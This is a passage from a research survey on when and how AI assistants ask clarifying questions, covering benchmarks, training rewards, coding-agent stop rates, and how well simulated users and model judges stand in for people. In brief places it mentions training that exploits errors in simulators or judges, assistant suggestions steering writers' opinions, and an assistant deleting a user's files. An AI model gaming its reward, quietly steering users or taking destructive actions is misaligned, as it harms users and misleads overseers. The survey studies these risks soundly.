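This result does not show that the preferences were real, because any written preference counted as a success, even if someone picked a neckline just to move on. The offer of examples may also have prompted some people to ask for them when they could have answered without them. Still, seven in ten or more got from "I'm not sure" to an answer with a little help, and they didn't always choose the same kind of help. Someone who wants to know what viscose is needs an explanation, and seeing three viscose sweaters may not tell them much.

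Saracay and colleagues then built simulated shoppers for clothes, films and books who need different kinds of help with different features. When shoppers could answer any question about any feature, GPT-5.2 and the shopper together picked the right item 57.0% of the time. When some features required examples or explanations, this fell to 27.7%. The five models tested, all since overtaken by newer ones, asked many questions and showed examples but did not volunteer explanations of technical features. Their examples often repeated what the shopper already knew. Replacing GPT-4.1-mini's item descriptions with full ones raised its success rate from 36% to 46% without changing its questions.

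These figures suggest that researchers may be wrong to score a question separately from what appears with it. For an undecided person, "Do you want a deep neckline?" is a different question when it appears next to two pictures than when it appears alone.

### A trial with 75 writers

Kim and colleagues tested their assistant with 75 people, who each wrote a story, a poem or a personal essay. Participants worked with the untrained Qwen, the same model prompted to explore, or the version trained by supervised fine-tuning and DPO. They had to complete at least eight turns and then rated the interaction from 1 to 10.

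Of the people who used the trained assistant, 84% gave a rating of 8 or more, compared with 80% for the untrained model and 72% for the prompted one. If each group had 25 people, these percentages correspond to 21, 20 and 18 people, so the trained and untrained groups differ by one person. A rough 95% interval for that difference runs from 17 percentage points in favour of the untrained model to 25 in favour of the trained assistant. A trial would need about 1,400 people in each group to reliably detect a true difference of 4 percentage points.

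People who used the trained assistant were also more satisfied with their text, took somewhat less time, and were already giving higher ratings at the third turn. These results make a benefit more plausible, but they come from the same few people, so they aren't independent evidence. The trial shows little more than that people don't hate being offered options. It can't confirm that discovery scores predict satisfaction. The prompted model had a higher discovery score than the untrained one in the simulations, but fewer people liked it in the trial. Chance could easily explain that difference too.

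In their comments, users of the untrained model said that it followed commands well but repeated itself and produced clichés. Some felt that the prompted model wasted time before starting, while one said its options "triggered thoughts and ideas of my own". Users praised the trained assistant for its suggestions and for creating something good from the start, but some found the options "overwhelming" or "a bit standardised", and one complained that it had deleted an idea they had asked it to adjust.

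The reward may have contributed to the first complaint. Because the length penalty is capped at 1, a response of 3,000 tokens is penalized no more than one of 1,250, and it still receives at least 1 if any two of its options reveal a wish. The reward also doesn't encourage fresh options, since a stock suggestion that matches the tree scores as high as an original one.

### A finished story behind every wish

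A language model builds the trees from existing works. It lists the specific features of a finished story, then rewrites the list in more and more general terms, so that "tabby cat" becomes "cat" and then "pet". An average work yields about 27 wishes. The simulated user then "discovers" wishes that the story already fulfilled before the conversation began.

This method also relies on a ground truth, which is what Kim and colleagues call the tree. It differs from recovering fixed hidden details mainly in what the user can say about those details. Petra's home base would earn a reward only if the school her tree was based on already had one. The method therefore can't reward the discoveries that Schön and Wiggins found most striking, which are good results that the designer did not originally intend.

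Kim and colleagues had people check the trees. In a sample of 314 pairs of wishes, raters judged that the specific wish concerned the same aspect as the general one in 85.7%. Among those pairs, they judged it meaningfully more specific in 85.1%. This confirms that the trees are mostly well formed, but not that people who want a story start at the top or move down in that order. Some poets, for example, probably begin with one particular cat and only later work out what the poem is about.

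Relying on this ground truth is less of a problem in training than in evaluation. Over hundreds of stories, the details of any one tree should matter little, and the model should learn a general habit of offering alternatives when the user is vague and developing one when the user is clear. That habit could help real people even if none of them has such a tree. But the discovery score is also the main evidence that the method works, and how it ranks methods depends on the assumption that users do have one.

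### Changes of mind

In DiscoverLLM, once a simulated user discovers a wish, they keep it, and later wishes can only add to it or make it more specific. The simulation therefore leaves out writers who broaden their subject from a cat to any animal, or who drop the animal and write about the kitchen instead. Saracay and colleagues make the same assumption about their shoppers and acknowledge that real shoppers' wishes may be less stable.

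Kim and colleagues reply that they found real reversals in only 4 of the 75 conversations in their human trial. In one, the user went from fantasy to a story "grounded in reality", and in another, the user asked for free verse and then for rhyme. They add that the simulation is already hard for assistants, and that letting users change their minds would make it harder.

The count is reassuring about short writing tasks, but it is probably too low. A language model flagged possible reversals and people checked only those, so the count leaves out any that the model missed. The researchers also excluded cases where a user chose one of the assistant's options and then switched to another, which they regarded as browsing. Participants spent about 15 minutes on a topic from a list, while someone who has worked on a novel for a year has had more time to change direction. A harder test could also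 rank the assistants differently. If an assistant pushes users quickly towards specific wishes, its score would fall more when those wishes turn out to be the wrong ones.

Language models have trouble with changing requests. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) took problems with known answers and invented a conversation history for each, in which the user adds details, corrects earlier ones and switches from a related task. The conversation always ends with the original problem, so a program can check the answer. With six such changes, GPT-5.5's accuracy in mathematics fell from 99.0% to 80.5%. These users announce every change ("How about Brooklyn?" after asking for New York). An undecided user who changes their mind without saying so gives the assistant much less information.

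### Discovery or steering

If people find out what they want by looking at options, whoever supplies the options has some influence over what they end up wanting. Kim and colleagues recognise this and distinguish discovery, in which the user already leans towards a cat without knowing it, from construction, in which the wish forms only because the assistant mentioned one. They model only discovery, so the simulated user can't adopt a wish that isn't in the tree. The simulation therefore can't be used to measure whether the assistant would create new wishes in a real person.

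There is evidence that AI suggestions steer writers. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied people who wrote about whether social media is good for society while an assistant, which had been given an opinion for or against, suggested ways to continue their sentences. The researchers interviewed 19 writers while replaying their sessions and analysed logs from 1,291 others, some of whom wrote without help. Topics that appeared in the suggestions were much more likely to appear in the essays, even in the parts people had written themselves.

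The writers nevertheless felt in control, because they could reject or edit anything. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Another said that the assistant had raised things they agreed with but "hadn't actually thought of" while writing. DiscoverLLM would count that as a discovered wish and add 1 to the reward, whereas Bhat and colleagues count it as influence. Both descriptions fit, and we can't tell from the writer's comments which is right. The same is true of the participant in the 75-person trial who felt that the assistant had "anticipated what I was thinking".

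The comparison is limited because the study used opinion essays, and its suggestions came from an old model, were deliberately slanted and appeared mid-sentence without being requested. The suggestions also depended on what the person had just typed, so some of the overlap in topics could have come from the writer. Someone who asks for three openings and compares them is in a better position to reject them all.

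Kim and colleagues can also reply that the usual alternative, writing the whole essay at once, is worse. People find it hard to move away from a complete, polished draft, so an assistant that explores in small steps and invites reactions should leave them more freedom. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) offers some support for this, finding that people's writing resembled an AI suggestion most when they had seen a complete answer and less when they had seen an outline. This suggests that a few rough openings should steer users less than a finished poem, although DiscoverLLM's reward gives full credit to either.

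Steering users toward an option is not always harmful. Someone with no animal in mind loses little if the assistant suggests a cat. Steering matters more when someone is writing a toast for their sister, because they may settle for a touching story that is only roughly true of her. It also matters more when thousands of people choose from the same standardised options.

Researchers could measure steering by randomly varying which options people see. If those who see cats end up with cats, those who see dogs end up with dogs, and both groups are equally happy, then the options determined what people chose. If people who see only dogs keep asking for something else, they probably already had a preference. DiscoverLLM's simulated users can never be content with a dog, because their tree already specifies a cat.

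## Whether to ask at all

Some people who ask for a wedding toast would rather see a draft right away and then say what is wrong with it. Others would be annoyed to get 300 words in the wrong tone when the assistant could have asked first. Questions take the user's time and wrong guesses waste work, so an assistant has to decide whether to ask before deciding what to ask.

Besides asking or guessing, a model can state an assumption ("I've kept this formal") and carry on, write several versions, or show a rough draft and revise it. Most benchmarks and training methods in this area allow for only asking or answering, which makes some of their results hard to interpret.

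### The cost of a question and the cost of a redo

Suppose a request has two readings, and the assistant thinks the likelier one is right with probability *p*. A question costs the user *c* minutes, and a wrong guess costs them *r* minutes. Guessing then loses (1 − *p*)*r* minutes on average, so asking is better than guessing when

$$c < (1-p)\,r$$

The table gives the average loss in minutes for four options when *p* is 0.7. The figures are invented:

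- A question costs one minute if the user is there to answer it.
- A wrong toast costs two minutes, and a wrong program that took an hour to write costs 60.
- A stated assumption takes 0.1 minutes to read. Users notice a wrong one immediately four times in five, and correcting it then costs one minute.
- Comparing two versions takes one minute for toasts and five for programs.

In the last row, the user is away for an hour, so asking a question delays the work by 60 minutes, and nobody reads the stated assumption in time.

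| Task | Guess | Ask | State an assumption | Make both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toast | 0.6 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| One-hour program, user present | 18 | 1 | 3.9 | 5 |
| One-hour program, user away | 18 | 60 | 18.1 | 5 |

The best option differs in each row. For the program with the user present, asking beats guessing unless the assistant is more than 98% sure. For the toast, asking never beats guessing, because the more likely of two readings always has a probability of at least 50%. If the assistant is 95% sure about the toast, a plain guess is best, with an average loss of 0.1 minutes.

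The tone question looks less valuable here than when a toast in the wrong tone was the final result, because the user can ask for another one. Showing a rough draft similarly makes asking less valuable on longer tasks. If the agent shows the user a sketch of the program after five minutes, and the user takes one minute to check it, the average loss is 1 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.5 minutes.

The calculation is less reliable if the user doesn't notice a wrong guess or can't undo it. It also counts a wrong draft as pure waste, although the person asking for a personal essay worked out what they wanted partly by rejecting drafts. For undecided users, *r* may be close to zero if the draft is short.

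### What developers tell their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents on how their models should behave, and both leave the decision of whether to ask largely to the model's judgment. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) gives the example of an assistant that deletes all of a user's files after being told to "clean up my desktop". To avoid such mistakes, OpenAI says the assistant should work out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals, and ask clarifying questions "as appropriate".

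An earlier version (OpenAI, 2024) had an "interactive" setting, on by default, in which the assistant was chatty and asked clarifying questions. With the setting off, the assistant was supposed to avoid chat and use little formatting, presumably because the output might go to a program that couldn't reply.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out Anthropic's intentions for its Claude models, says Claude should ask "in cases of genuine ambiguity". But its list of annoying behaviours includes asking more questions "than necessary for simple agentic tasks", meaning tasks in which the model acts on the user's behalf. It also recommends offering several versions in some cases. Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want a few to choose from, so giving only one would take the request too literally.

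These rules fit the calculation reasonably well, since a simple task is usually easy to redo and a deleted file may be impossible to recover. But words such as "genuine" and "necessary" are open to interpretation, so two models could both follow the rules and ask at very different rates.

### How often coding agents stop to ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. This is roughly the right pattern, because complex tasks tend to take more work to redo. The researchers warn that the agent may still stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions, and that product features such as a planning mode may affect how often it asks.

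Many of the stops were not about unclear requests. Claude, which also did the classifying, gave these as the most common reasons:

| Reason for stopping | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

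The most common reason to ask combines two of the options in the calculation, since the agent asks by describing alternatives. Describing alternatives takes less work than building them all, and the resulting question is easier to answer than an open one.

Independent data show much less asking. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs. Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns. Users interrupted it in 4.5% of turns and pushed back, with corrections, rejections or reports that something had failed, after about 46% of prompts. Baumann and colleagues were surprised that the agent's rate of asking was so much lower than Anthropic's figure. The two datasets cover different groups of users and may define a stop differently.

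The pushback suggests that the agent could usefully ask more often, but a question would have prevented only some of it. A user who reports a crash is usually complaining about a bug, not a misunderstanding. Most turns were also short, with a median of about 20 seconds, so a wrong guess often took no more of the user's time than a question would have. The longest one in a thousand lasted at least 55 minutes, and a misunderstanding there wastes far more time. An average of 3% could therefore mean that the agent asks too often in short turns and too rarely in long ones.

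### Removing information from real requests

Only a tie rule discouraged needless questions in Zhang, Knox and Choi's training, and the image assistants stopped asking too soon when they could choose. Neither project tested the decision whether to ask on a wide range of ordinary requests. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) introduces VagueBench, a benchmark for this.

They started with more than 100,000 queries to a commercial AI assistant, from users who had agreed to share them. After filtering, they kept the 4,930 that seemed complete enough to answer without a question. Language models listed what each user wanted done and the details of how to do it, on average 1.4 tasks and 4.6 details per query. The researchers then produced two vaguer versions of each query:

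- **Complete:** "Help me summarize this article into five bullet points focusing on the economic implications"
- **Task removed:** "Work on this article, five bullet points, focusing on the economic implications"
- **Task and details removed:** "Help me work on this article"

The second version keeps 77% of the listed information on average, and the third keeps 19%. A simulated user has the complete query and reveals a missing piece only when the assistant's question matches it. Otherwise the simulated user replies with something like "you decide for me".

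Zhang, Bao and colleagues tested seven models with an ordinary system prompt, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken. None asked a clarifying question on more than 9% of the queries with the task removed, or 11% of those with both removed. The four open models asked on fewer than 4% of either kind, and the larger ones asked only slightly more often than the smaller ones. The researchers conclude that the models had learned to answer directly and were not simply unable to ask.

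Their next test supports this. They told one of the models, Qwen3.5-27B, that it could ask one question at a time when it thought this was necessary. It then asked far more often, but it asked about complete queries too. The table shows the percentage of queries that led to a question:

| Version of Qwen3.5-27B | Task removed | Both removed | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
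| Prompted to ask | 38.4 | 47.2 | 42.8 |
| Uncertainty of Thoughts | 58.8 | 62.4 | 56.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0 | 85.6 | 6.4 |
| DialogGRPO | 88.4 | 91.2 | 5.2 |

The prompted model asked clarifying questions slightly more often about complete queries than about queries with the task removed. The instruction made it ask questions but didn't make it better at recognizing when one was needed. Uncertainty of Thoughts, which plans questions by estimating uncertainty as the model runs, also barely distinguished the three kinds of query. Both trained versions distinguished complete queries from vague ones very clearly.

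### A graph of possible conversations

DialogGRPO, the method in the last row, gives each question its own reward without running a simulated user during training. It does this by mapping out possible conversations beforehand:

1. Each point in a graph stands for a set of known facts about what the user wants. The starting point contains whatever the vague query already says.
2. A strong language model that can see the missing facts proposes several questions at each point.
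3. A simulated user answers each question. If the answer adds a fact, the question leads to a new point. If it adds nothing, the question stays in the comparison as a poor example.
4. When two conversations have uncovered the same facts in a different order, the method merges them into one point. It stops expanding a branch when all the facts are known, when a language model judges that they are enough for a good answer, or when the conversation reaches a length limit.
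5. The model in training learns from the questions at each point, and gives more weight to those with higher rewards.

The reward for a useful question joins its immediate gain to its later value:

$$R = \alpha \min(n, \delta) + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(F_k - \lambda L_k\big)$$

Here *n* is the number of new facts the answer reveals, α is the credit for each, and δ caps the number that count. The second term averages over *K* sampled continuations of the conversation. $F_k$ is how well the facts known at the end of continuation *k* cover what the user wanted, $L_k$ is its length, and λ is the penalty for each further question. A question that reveals nothing gets the average later value at that point minus λ.

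The next table applies this to "Help me work on this article", with invented later values, α at 0.1 and λ at 0.05:

| Question | New facts | Immediate gain | Later value | Reward | Training weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "What should I do with it?" | 1 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 2.6 |
| "What format and focus do you want?" | 2 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 1.5 |
| "Who wrote it?" | 0 | – | – | 0.675 | 0.25 |

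The first question has the highest reward although it reveals less, because knowing the task makes the rest of the conversation more useful. The weights come from standardising the rewards within the group, as in Mukherjee and colleagues' reward-weighted fine-tuning, and taking the exponential, with the parameter that controls how sharply the weights differ set to 1. The main difference from their method is that each question has its own weight, rather than one weight applying to the whole conversation.

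Removing the later value from the reward lowered the quality of the final answers, while removing the immediate gain mainly reduced how much each question uncovered. The trained model recovered 0.76 missing facts per turn when only the task was missing and 0.87 when both were. A query with both removed lacks about five facts on average, so recovering them all at that rate would take five or six questions, more than most people would tolerate before getting a restaurant recommendation.

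Zhang, Bao and colleagues say that comparing questions also taught the model when not to ask, because the comparison suppresses asking when every possible question is poor. Their formula doesn't seem to do this. If all the questions at a point are equally poor, each gets an advantage of 0 and a weight of 1, so the model still learns to imitate them. And the version trained only with supervised fine-tuning, which had no such comparison, asked questions for just 6.4% of complete queries. The model more likely learned when not to ask from examples in which it already had enough information and answered.

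### Whether the extra questions helped

VagueBench also measures coverage, which compares the final answer with the listed tasks and details. The score runs from 0 to 1, and omissions and unsupported assumptions both lower it.

| Version of Qwen3.5-27B | Task removed | Both removed | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| DialogGRPO | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Gain | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.16 |

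After training, coverage rose by 0.16 on complete queries, although the model asked clarifying questions on only 5% of them. Training must therefore have improved the answers themselves. The gain was no larger when only the task was missing, so the questions may have contributed very little there. When the details were missing too, the gain was nearly twice as large, which is much better evidence that asking helped.

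A comparison with CollabLLM leads to the same conclusion. Both methods started from Llama 3.1 8B. On queries with only the task removed, CollabLLM asked 3.2% of the time and reached a coverage of 0.59, while DialogGRPO asked 76.6% of the time and reached 0.61. When the details were removed too, CollabLLM's coverage was 0.37 and DialogGRPO's was 0.49. The missing task in a request such as "Work on this article, five bullet points" is easy enough to guess that a model loses almost no coverage by guessing.

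VagueBench counts every direct answer to a vague query as a mistake. In a check of this standard, two graduate students thought that 96% to 100% of the vague queries called for a clarifying question. But the students saw the complete query next to each vague one, so they knew what was missing. Someone who saw only the vague query might have been willing to guess.

The benchmark also has no category for most alternatives to asking. It counts a model as answering if the model recommends three restaurants and then asks whether the user has other preferences. The figure of under 11% therefore excludes cases where a model made a reasonable guess and invited a correction. *ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, goes further and lists "I will assume the data is sorted" as a way of failing to clarify. That is fair if nobody reads the assumption before the agent finishes, but if the user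 is watching, stating it may take less of their time than asking a question.

A language model labeled these queries "complete", meaning that a competent assistant could answer them well without asking, but it had no information about what else the user cared about. A detailed restaurant request, for example, may still leave out an allergy. Of the complete queries, 5.2% prompted a question. Some of those questions may have been good ones, and some of the direct answers to the other queries may have missed something important.

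The filtering also removed requests that were vague to begin with. The filter's instructions give "Help me write an email", with no recipient or subject, as an example to reject. The remaining requests came from people who said clearly what they wanted, and were made vague afterwards, so the data is unlikely to include anyone who had not yet decided what to write. Creative requests are also scarce, at 4.4% of the 4,930 queries. If the proportions are the same in the 250 queries used for testing, only about 11 of those are creative, so the results provide very little evidence about toasts and poems.

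The training transferred only partly to a different kind of vagueness. On ambiguous questions from AmbigQA, the trained Qwen asked 16% of the time and a trained Gemma model 34%, both up from about 1% but far below the 88% to 91% on VagueBench. The models may have learned to recognise the researchers' way of shortening a query, since the vaguest versions are typically five to ten tokens long. Zhang, Bao and colleagues say developers should adjust how often a model asks to suit the application.

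### Training on the choice itself

Another approach is to train the model on pairs of responses, one that asks a question and one that answers directly. Chen and Sun (2025) do this in *Learning to clarify* with a method called action-based contrastive self-training (ACT). They start from existing conversations and treat what the assistant did at each turn as correct. A language model then writes the rejected response, which is a direct answer if the assistant asked a question and a question if the assistant answered.

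Ordinary DPO would train on these fixed pairs, but ACT also has the model write its own response at each turn. If this response takes the correct action, a simulation continues the conversation and checks whether it ends with the right answer. If it does, the model's response replaces the preferred response in the pair, and if not, it replaces the rejected one. A clarifying question can therefore be rejected even when asking was correct, if the model asked the wrong thing or misused the reply.

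With only 50 training conversations about tables and text, supervised fine-tuning scored 69.0 out of 100 at recognising when a question was ambiguous. DPO on the fixed pairs scored 74.8 and ACT 82.2. The score averages performance on asking and on answering, so a model can't do well by always asking. When Chen and Sun chose the two actions in each pair at random, results were worse, which suggests the contrast between asking and answering matters.

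ACT works well when the data show the right action, but many requests have no single right action. If the assistant in a training conversation happened to ask about the tone of a toast, ACT would treat writing a short draft instead as a mistake.

In *SpeakRL*, Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train an agent for tasks such as booking restaurants and trains. Their stated aim was to balance asking and acting. The reward combines a check that the model's reasoning and question appear in the required format with a model judge's rating of the question for qualities such as relevance and clarity.

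Neither part of the reward depends on whether the booking succeeds or penalizes a needless question. A model that correctly decides not to ask may even lose some of the format reward. Any balance between asking and acting probably comes from the training data, 25,000 synthetic conversations that mark where clarification is needed. The share of completed tasks on a standard booking benchmark still rose from 26% to 46%, slightly above Claude Sonnet 4.0's 44%. Conversations did not get longer, which suggests that the agent didn't start asking indiscriminately. The result is weaker evidence of transfer because Acikgoz and colleagues built their training conversations from dialogues in the same benchmark.

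### Fewer questions that users can answer

A model can also ask too many questions at once, such as five when two would do. Vijayvargiya and colleagues addressed this in CLARITI, the small model that asks about incomplete bug reports. On 250 test bugs, its questions led to about as many repairs as GPT-5's (three more), but it asked 41% fewer questions, an average of 3.0 per report compared with GPT-5's 5.1.

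The reward averages four scores, each between 0 and 1:

- **New:** the share of questions that the report doesn't already answer. If the report says that a build fails with exit code 1, asking for the exit code lowers this score.
- **Specific:** the share that don't repeat each other or reuse a question from other reports.
- **Answerable:** the share whose answers appear in the full report.
- **Relevant:** the average importance of the information the questions ask for.

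A set of questions must pass each check before it can get any credit for the next one. The order matters because the user can easily answer a question that the report already answers, so without the first check, such a question would score well on the third.

The reward doesn't explicitly penalize the number of questions, but each score is an average, so adding a weak question lowers it. Two answerable questions score 1 for answerability, and adding one that the user can't answer lowers the score to 2/3. In one case, GPT-5 asked only questions that the user couldn't answer, while CLARITI asked nothing. Vijayvargiya and colleagues think this restraint is probably a side effect of the reward rather than a separately learned rule.

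CLARITI also used a larger share of its questions to ask about error messages and other signs of failure (26%, compared with 10% for GPT-5). The paper's analysis had linked this kind of information most strongly to successful repairs. In a case about stray spaces in a PDF, CLARITI began by asking for screenshots of the correct and incorrect output. GPT-5, among other things, asked the user to check whether the spaces were explicit or came from the typesetting system, which someone reporting the problem is unlikely to know.

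Even so, only 37% of CLARITI's questions were answerable by this standard, almost the same share as GPT-5's. The user could answer about one of its three questions. The standard may be too strict, since a real user could run a command or take a screenshot that the original report didn't include. It may also be too lenient, because the person who reports a bug doesn't always know everything that ends up in the report.

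Vijayvargiya and colleagues also argue that unanswerable questions do active harm by cluttering the information the coding agent receives. They cite the large drop in repairs without the answerability reward. But something else must have changed as well, because answerability fell only from 37% to 34%. Questions from GPT-5 Nano, a smaller version of GPT-5, were no more answerable than that and still led to more repairs (29.6% of bugs, against 24.4%).

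*CONTRA* (2026) reports that coding agents often fail to ask important questions when the model decides whether to ask, and that they sometimes ask about things the requirements already state. Its method looks for questions whose answers would change what the program does, which is close to requiring that a question have some value of information. The method found more of the necessary questions than Claude Code did with the same underlying model.

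The timing of questions also matters. In *SWE-Clar* (2026), two models built software for simulated clients, either asking all their questions before they started or continuing to ask as they coded. Asking first worked better. One model succeeded on 30 tasks only when it asked first and on 7 only when it could keep asking, and for the other model the counts were 29 and 3. This may be because late answers make it harder for the agent to keep track of which earlier assumptions still hold. Asking first also suits a user who is about to leave the desk. But some gaps in a request become visible only once part of the program exists, which may be why a few tasks needed later questions.

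## Whether simulated users and model judges can stand in for people

Training a model to ask questions takes more conversations than people could reasonably supply. M R and colleagues trained their image assistant for up to 300 rounds of 256 conversations, or nearly 77,000. In *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025), conversations between people and assistants took more than 20 minutes and cost about $6 on average. At those rates, 77,000 conversations would take more than 25,000 hours and cost over $450,000. A simulated conversation cost about ten cents. Each result also needs a rating, and when a request has no correct answer, a model judge usually provides it.

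Replacing people with simulated users and model judges can go wrong in three ways. The simulated user may behave unlike people, for example by answering 20 questions about a toast when a person might give up. The judge may give a high score to a toast that the person giving it would dislike. And training can teach the model to exploit errors in either, because it reinforces whatever raises the score, whether or not a person would like it.

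### The same tasks with people and with simulated users

Dou and colleagues asked 107 people to get help with maths problems or to write documents such as emails, blog posts and stories. The participants held 909 conversations with nine assistants and rated each conversation from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then played the user in the same tasks, and a model judge rated the results. The researchers grouped the ratings by assistant and by difficulty level or document type, which gave 27 groups. They averaged the ratings in each group and compared how the groups ranked under simulated and human ratings. The correlation between the two was 0.61 for maths and 0.55 for documents. When the simulated user had a detailed profile of the person it was imitating, the correlations rose to 0.77 and 0.70.

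For documents, much of this agreement could come from distinguishing two models in Microsoft's Phi-3 series from the other assistants, which people rated about equally. If people ranked all six groups with those two models below the other 21, a simulator that did the same and ordered those 21 at random would get an average correlation of 0.52. The profiles also came from the conversations that the simulator was imitating and listed what the person had wanted in the document, so no such profile would exist for a new user.

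*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison, in customer service. In it, 451 people played customers in 165 airline and shopping tasks, and 31 simulators played the same customers with the same agent. The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. The table shows some of the differences in behaviour, and its customer service figures are for GPT-4o as the simulated user.

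| Measure | People | Simulated users | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per message, maths | 15.5 | 89.5 | Dou and colleagues |
| Words per message, documents | 32.6 | 123.9 | Dou and colleagues |
| Short messages, customer service | 29.0% | 1.0% | Zhou and colleagues |
| Polite messages, customer service | 15.3% | 49.0% | Zhou and colleagues |
| Messages that change approach | 8.4% | 19.1% | Zhou and colleagues |

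When the agent made mistakes, people complained ("This is ridiculous"), while simulators politely tried something else. Simulators also supplied too much information. A real customer typically starts with "Hi, I need help with a return under Sarah", whereas a simulator often gives a full name, an email address and an order number. This may be the most damaging difference for research on clarifying questions, because the agent has nothing left to ask a user who volunteers everything. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites similar findings about simulated pupils and searchers, who show a "curse of knowledge".

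An agent's measured success also depends on which model simulates the user. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) changed only the model that played the customer, and the agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. They then had people play the customer in 18 of the tasks. For participants in the United States, success rates differed from the simulated ones by 15.1 percentage points on average across difficulty levels. The gap was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English, so an assistant tuned on simulated users could serve some people much worse than others.

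Simulation did not always make the tasks easier. On tasks that the agent had failed in all five attempts with a simulated customer, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. Some of that success is to be expected, since Seshadri and colleagues chose the tasks because of those failures, and five attempts is a small sample.

Users seem harder to simulate on writing tasks than on coding tasks. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to describe how users behaved in real and simulated conversations, grouped similar descriptions, and compared how common each group was. On its measure, where 0 means identical behaviour, two sets of real users differed by 0.02 on writing tasks. The best general-purpose model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, differed from real users by 0.47 on writing and 0.25 on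 coding. Part of the gap may exist because the real users had talked to older assistants than the simulated users did. Larger models were not consistently better at simulating users.

Asking a simulator to be more realistic doesn't reliably help. When Zhou and colleagues gave a simulator instructions based on their own findings, some of its habits moved closer to people's, but its overall resemblance score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Fine-tuning on real users' messages has had mixed results. UserLM-8b, a model trained this way, wrote most like real users in Mehri and colleagues' comparison, but its training data overlapped with the test. In Zhou and colleagues' customer service tasks, it did poorly and sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. A small model trained on chat logs can probably write like someone with a vague request, but has trouble sticking to a detailed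 role. The first ability seems more important when the request is for something like a poem.

Some comparisons are more favourable to simulated users. In *SWE-Together* (2026), four annotators tried to pick the session with the real user from pairs of coding sessions. They picked the simulated one 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. *LM Agents for Coordinating Multi-User Information Gathering* (2025) replaced one simulated colleague with a person in 100 cases and got similar conversations and results, although the people asked the agent more clarifying questions. In both studies, the user had a definite task or a set of documents to work from, which someone who hasn't yet worked out what they want would not have.

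### Judges of creative writing

A model judge agrees with some groups of people more than others. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) describes earlier research in which lay readers often preferred AI stories while experts consistently favoured human ones. It attributes the conflict to different types of reader, one of which consists largely of lay readers who care about rich but accessible language. In *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025), a judge's novelty scores predicted the preferences of both experts (odds ratio 1.88) and crowdworkers, but its scores for how well the wording worked in context matched only the crowdworkers' preferences.

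Judges can also contradict themselves. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a judge to rate story plots from 1 to 5. Plots by people averaged 2.69 and plots by language models 2.02, but scores varied so much within each group that a random human plot would beat a random generated one only about three times in four. Small changes to the prompt changed the verdicts. When a judge evaluated the same item three times, it was consistent in only 40% of cases. This inconsistency is less harmful in training than a steady preference for the wrong thing, because random errors average out over thousands of comparisons and a steady preference does not.

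Polish may be one such preference, and rubrics don't remove it. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), three people scored Korean essays with a writing rubric. Each gave all four language models a higher average than the students, by 9 to 31 points. They agreed less about creativity and natural phrasing than about the total. Length is another such preference, and *SAGE* (2026) lists a bias towards longer text among the known faults of model judges. It proposes several rounds of checking for literary judgments. Its model evaluators then agreed with each other more than 94% of the time, but this doesn't show that they would agree with readers.

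Rubrics do help when a criterion names something visible in the text, which is where judges came closest to human raters in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026). When a criterion depended on conventions that only the human raters knew, all the language models erred in the same direction. Tan, Choy and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks*, had several models discuss whether a story was coherent, realistic and complete. The models' verdicts were about as accurate as a single human annotator's.

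But judges can disagree even when the criteria are narrow. In *QUIET*, Zou and Xu (2026) removed parts of a story and asked models to fill the gaps. Each gap had a requirement, such as explaining what was wrong with the narrator's brain. The judges agreed only weakly on how well the answers met these requirements (0.27, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Replacing a six-point scale with a three-point one made no difference.

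People aren't always better judges than models. Rashkin, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Help Me Write a Story*, damaged short stories, for example by deleting or swapping sentences, and asked models for feedback. Of the stories that Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, rated perfect, 48% were damaged. But the human annotators agreed only moderately (0.33) on whether the feedback had found the biggest problem. On summaries, *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) found that two model judges agreed with experts better than crowdworkers did on three of four criteria. A model judge may therefore reasonably replace crowdworkers on some tasks, though summaries are easier to check than poems.

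### Good writing and what this person wanted

These comparisons mostly concern whether a text is good in general. A clarifying question is supposed to make the text right for one person, and a judge who doesn't know what that person wanted can't tell whether it did.

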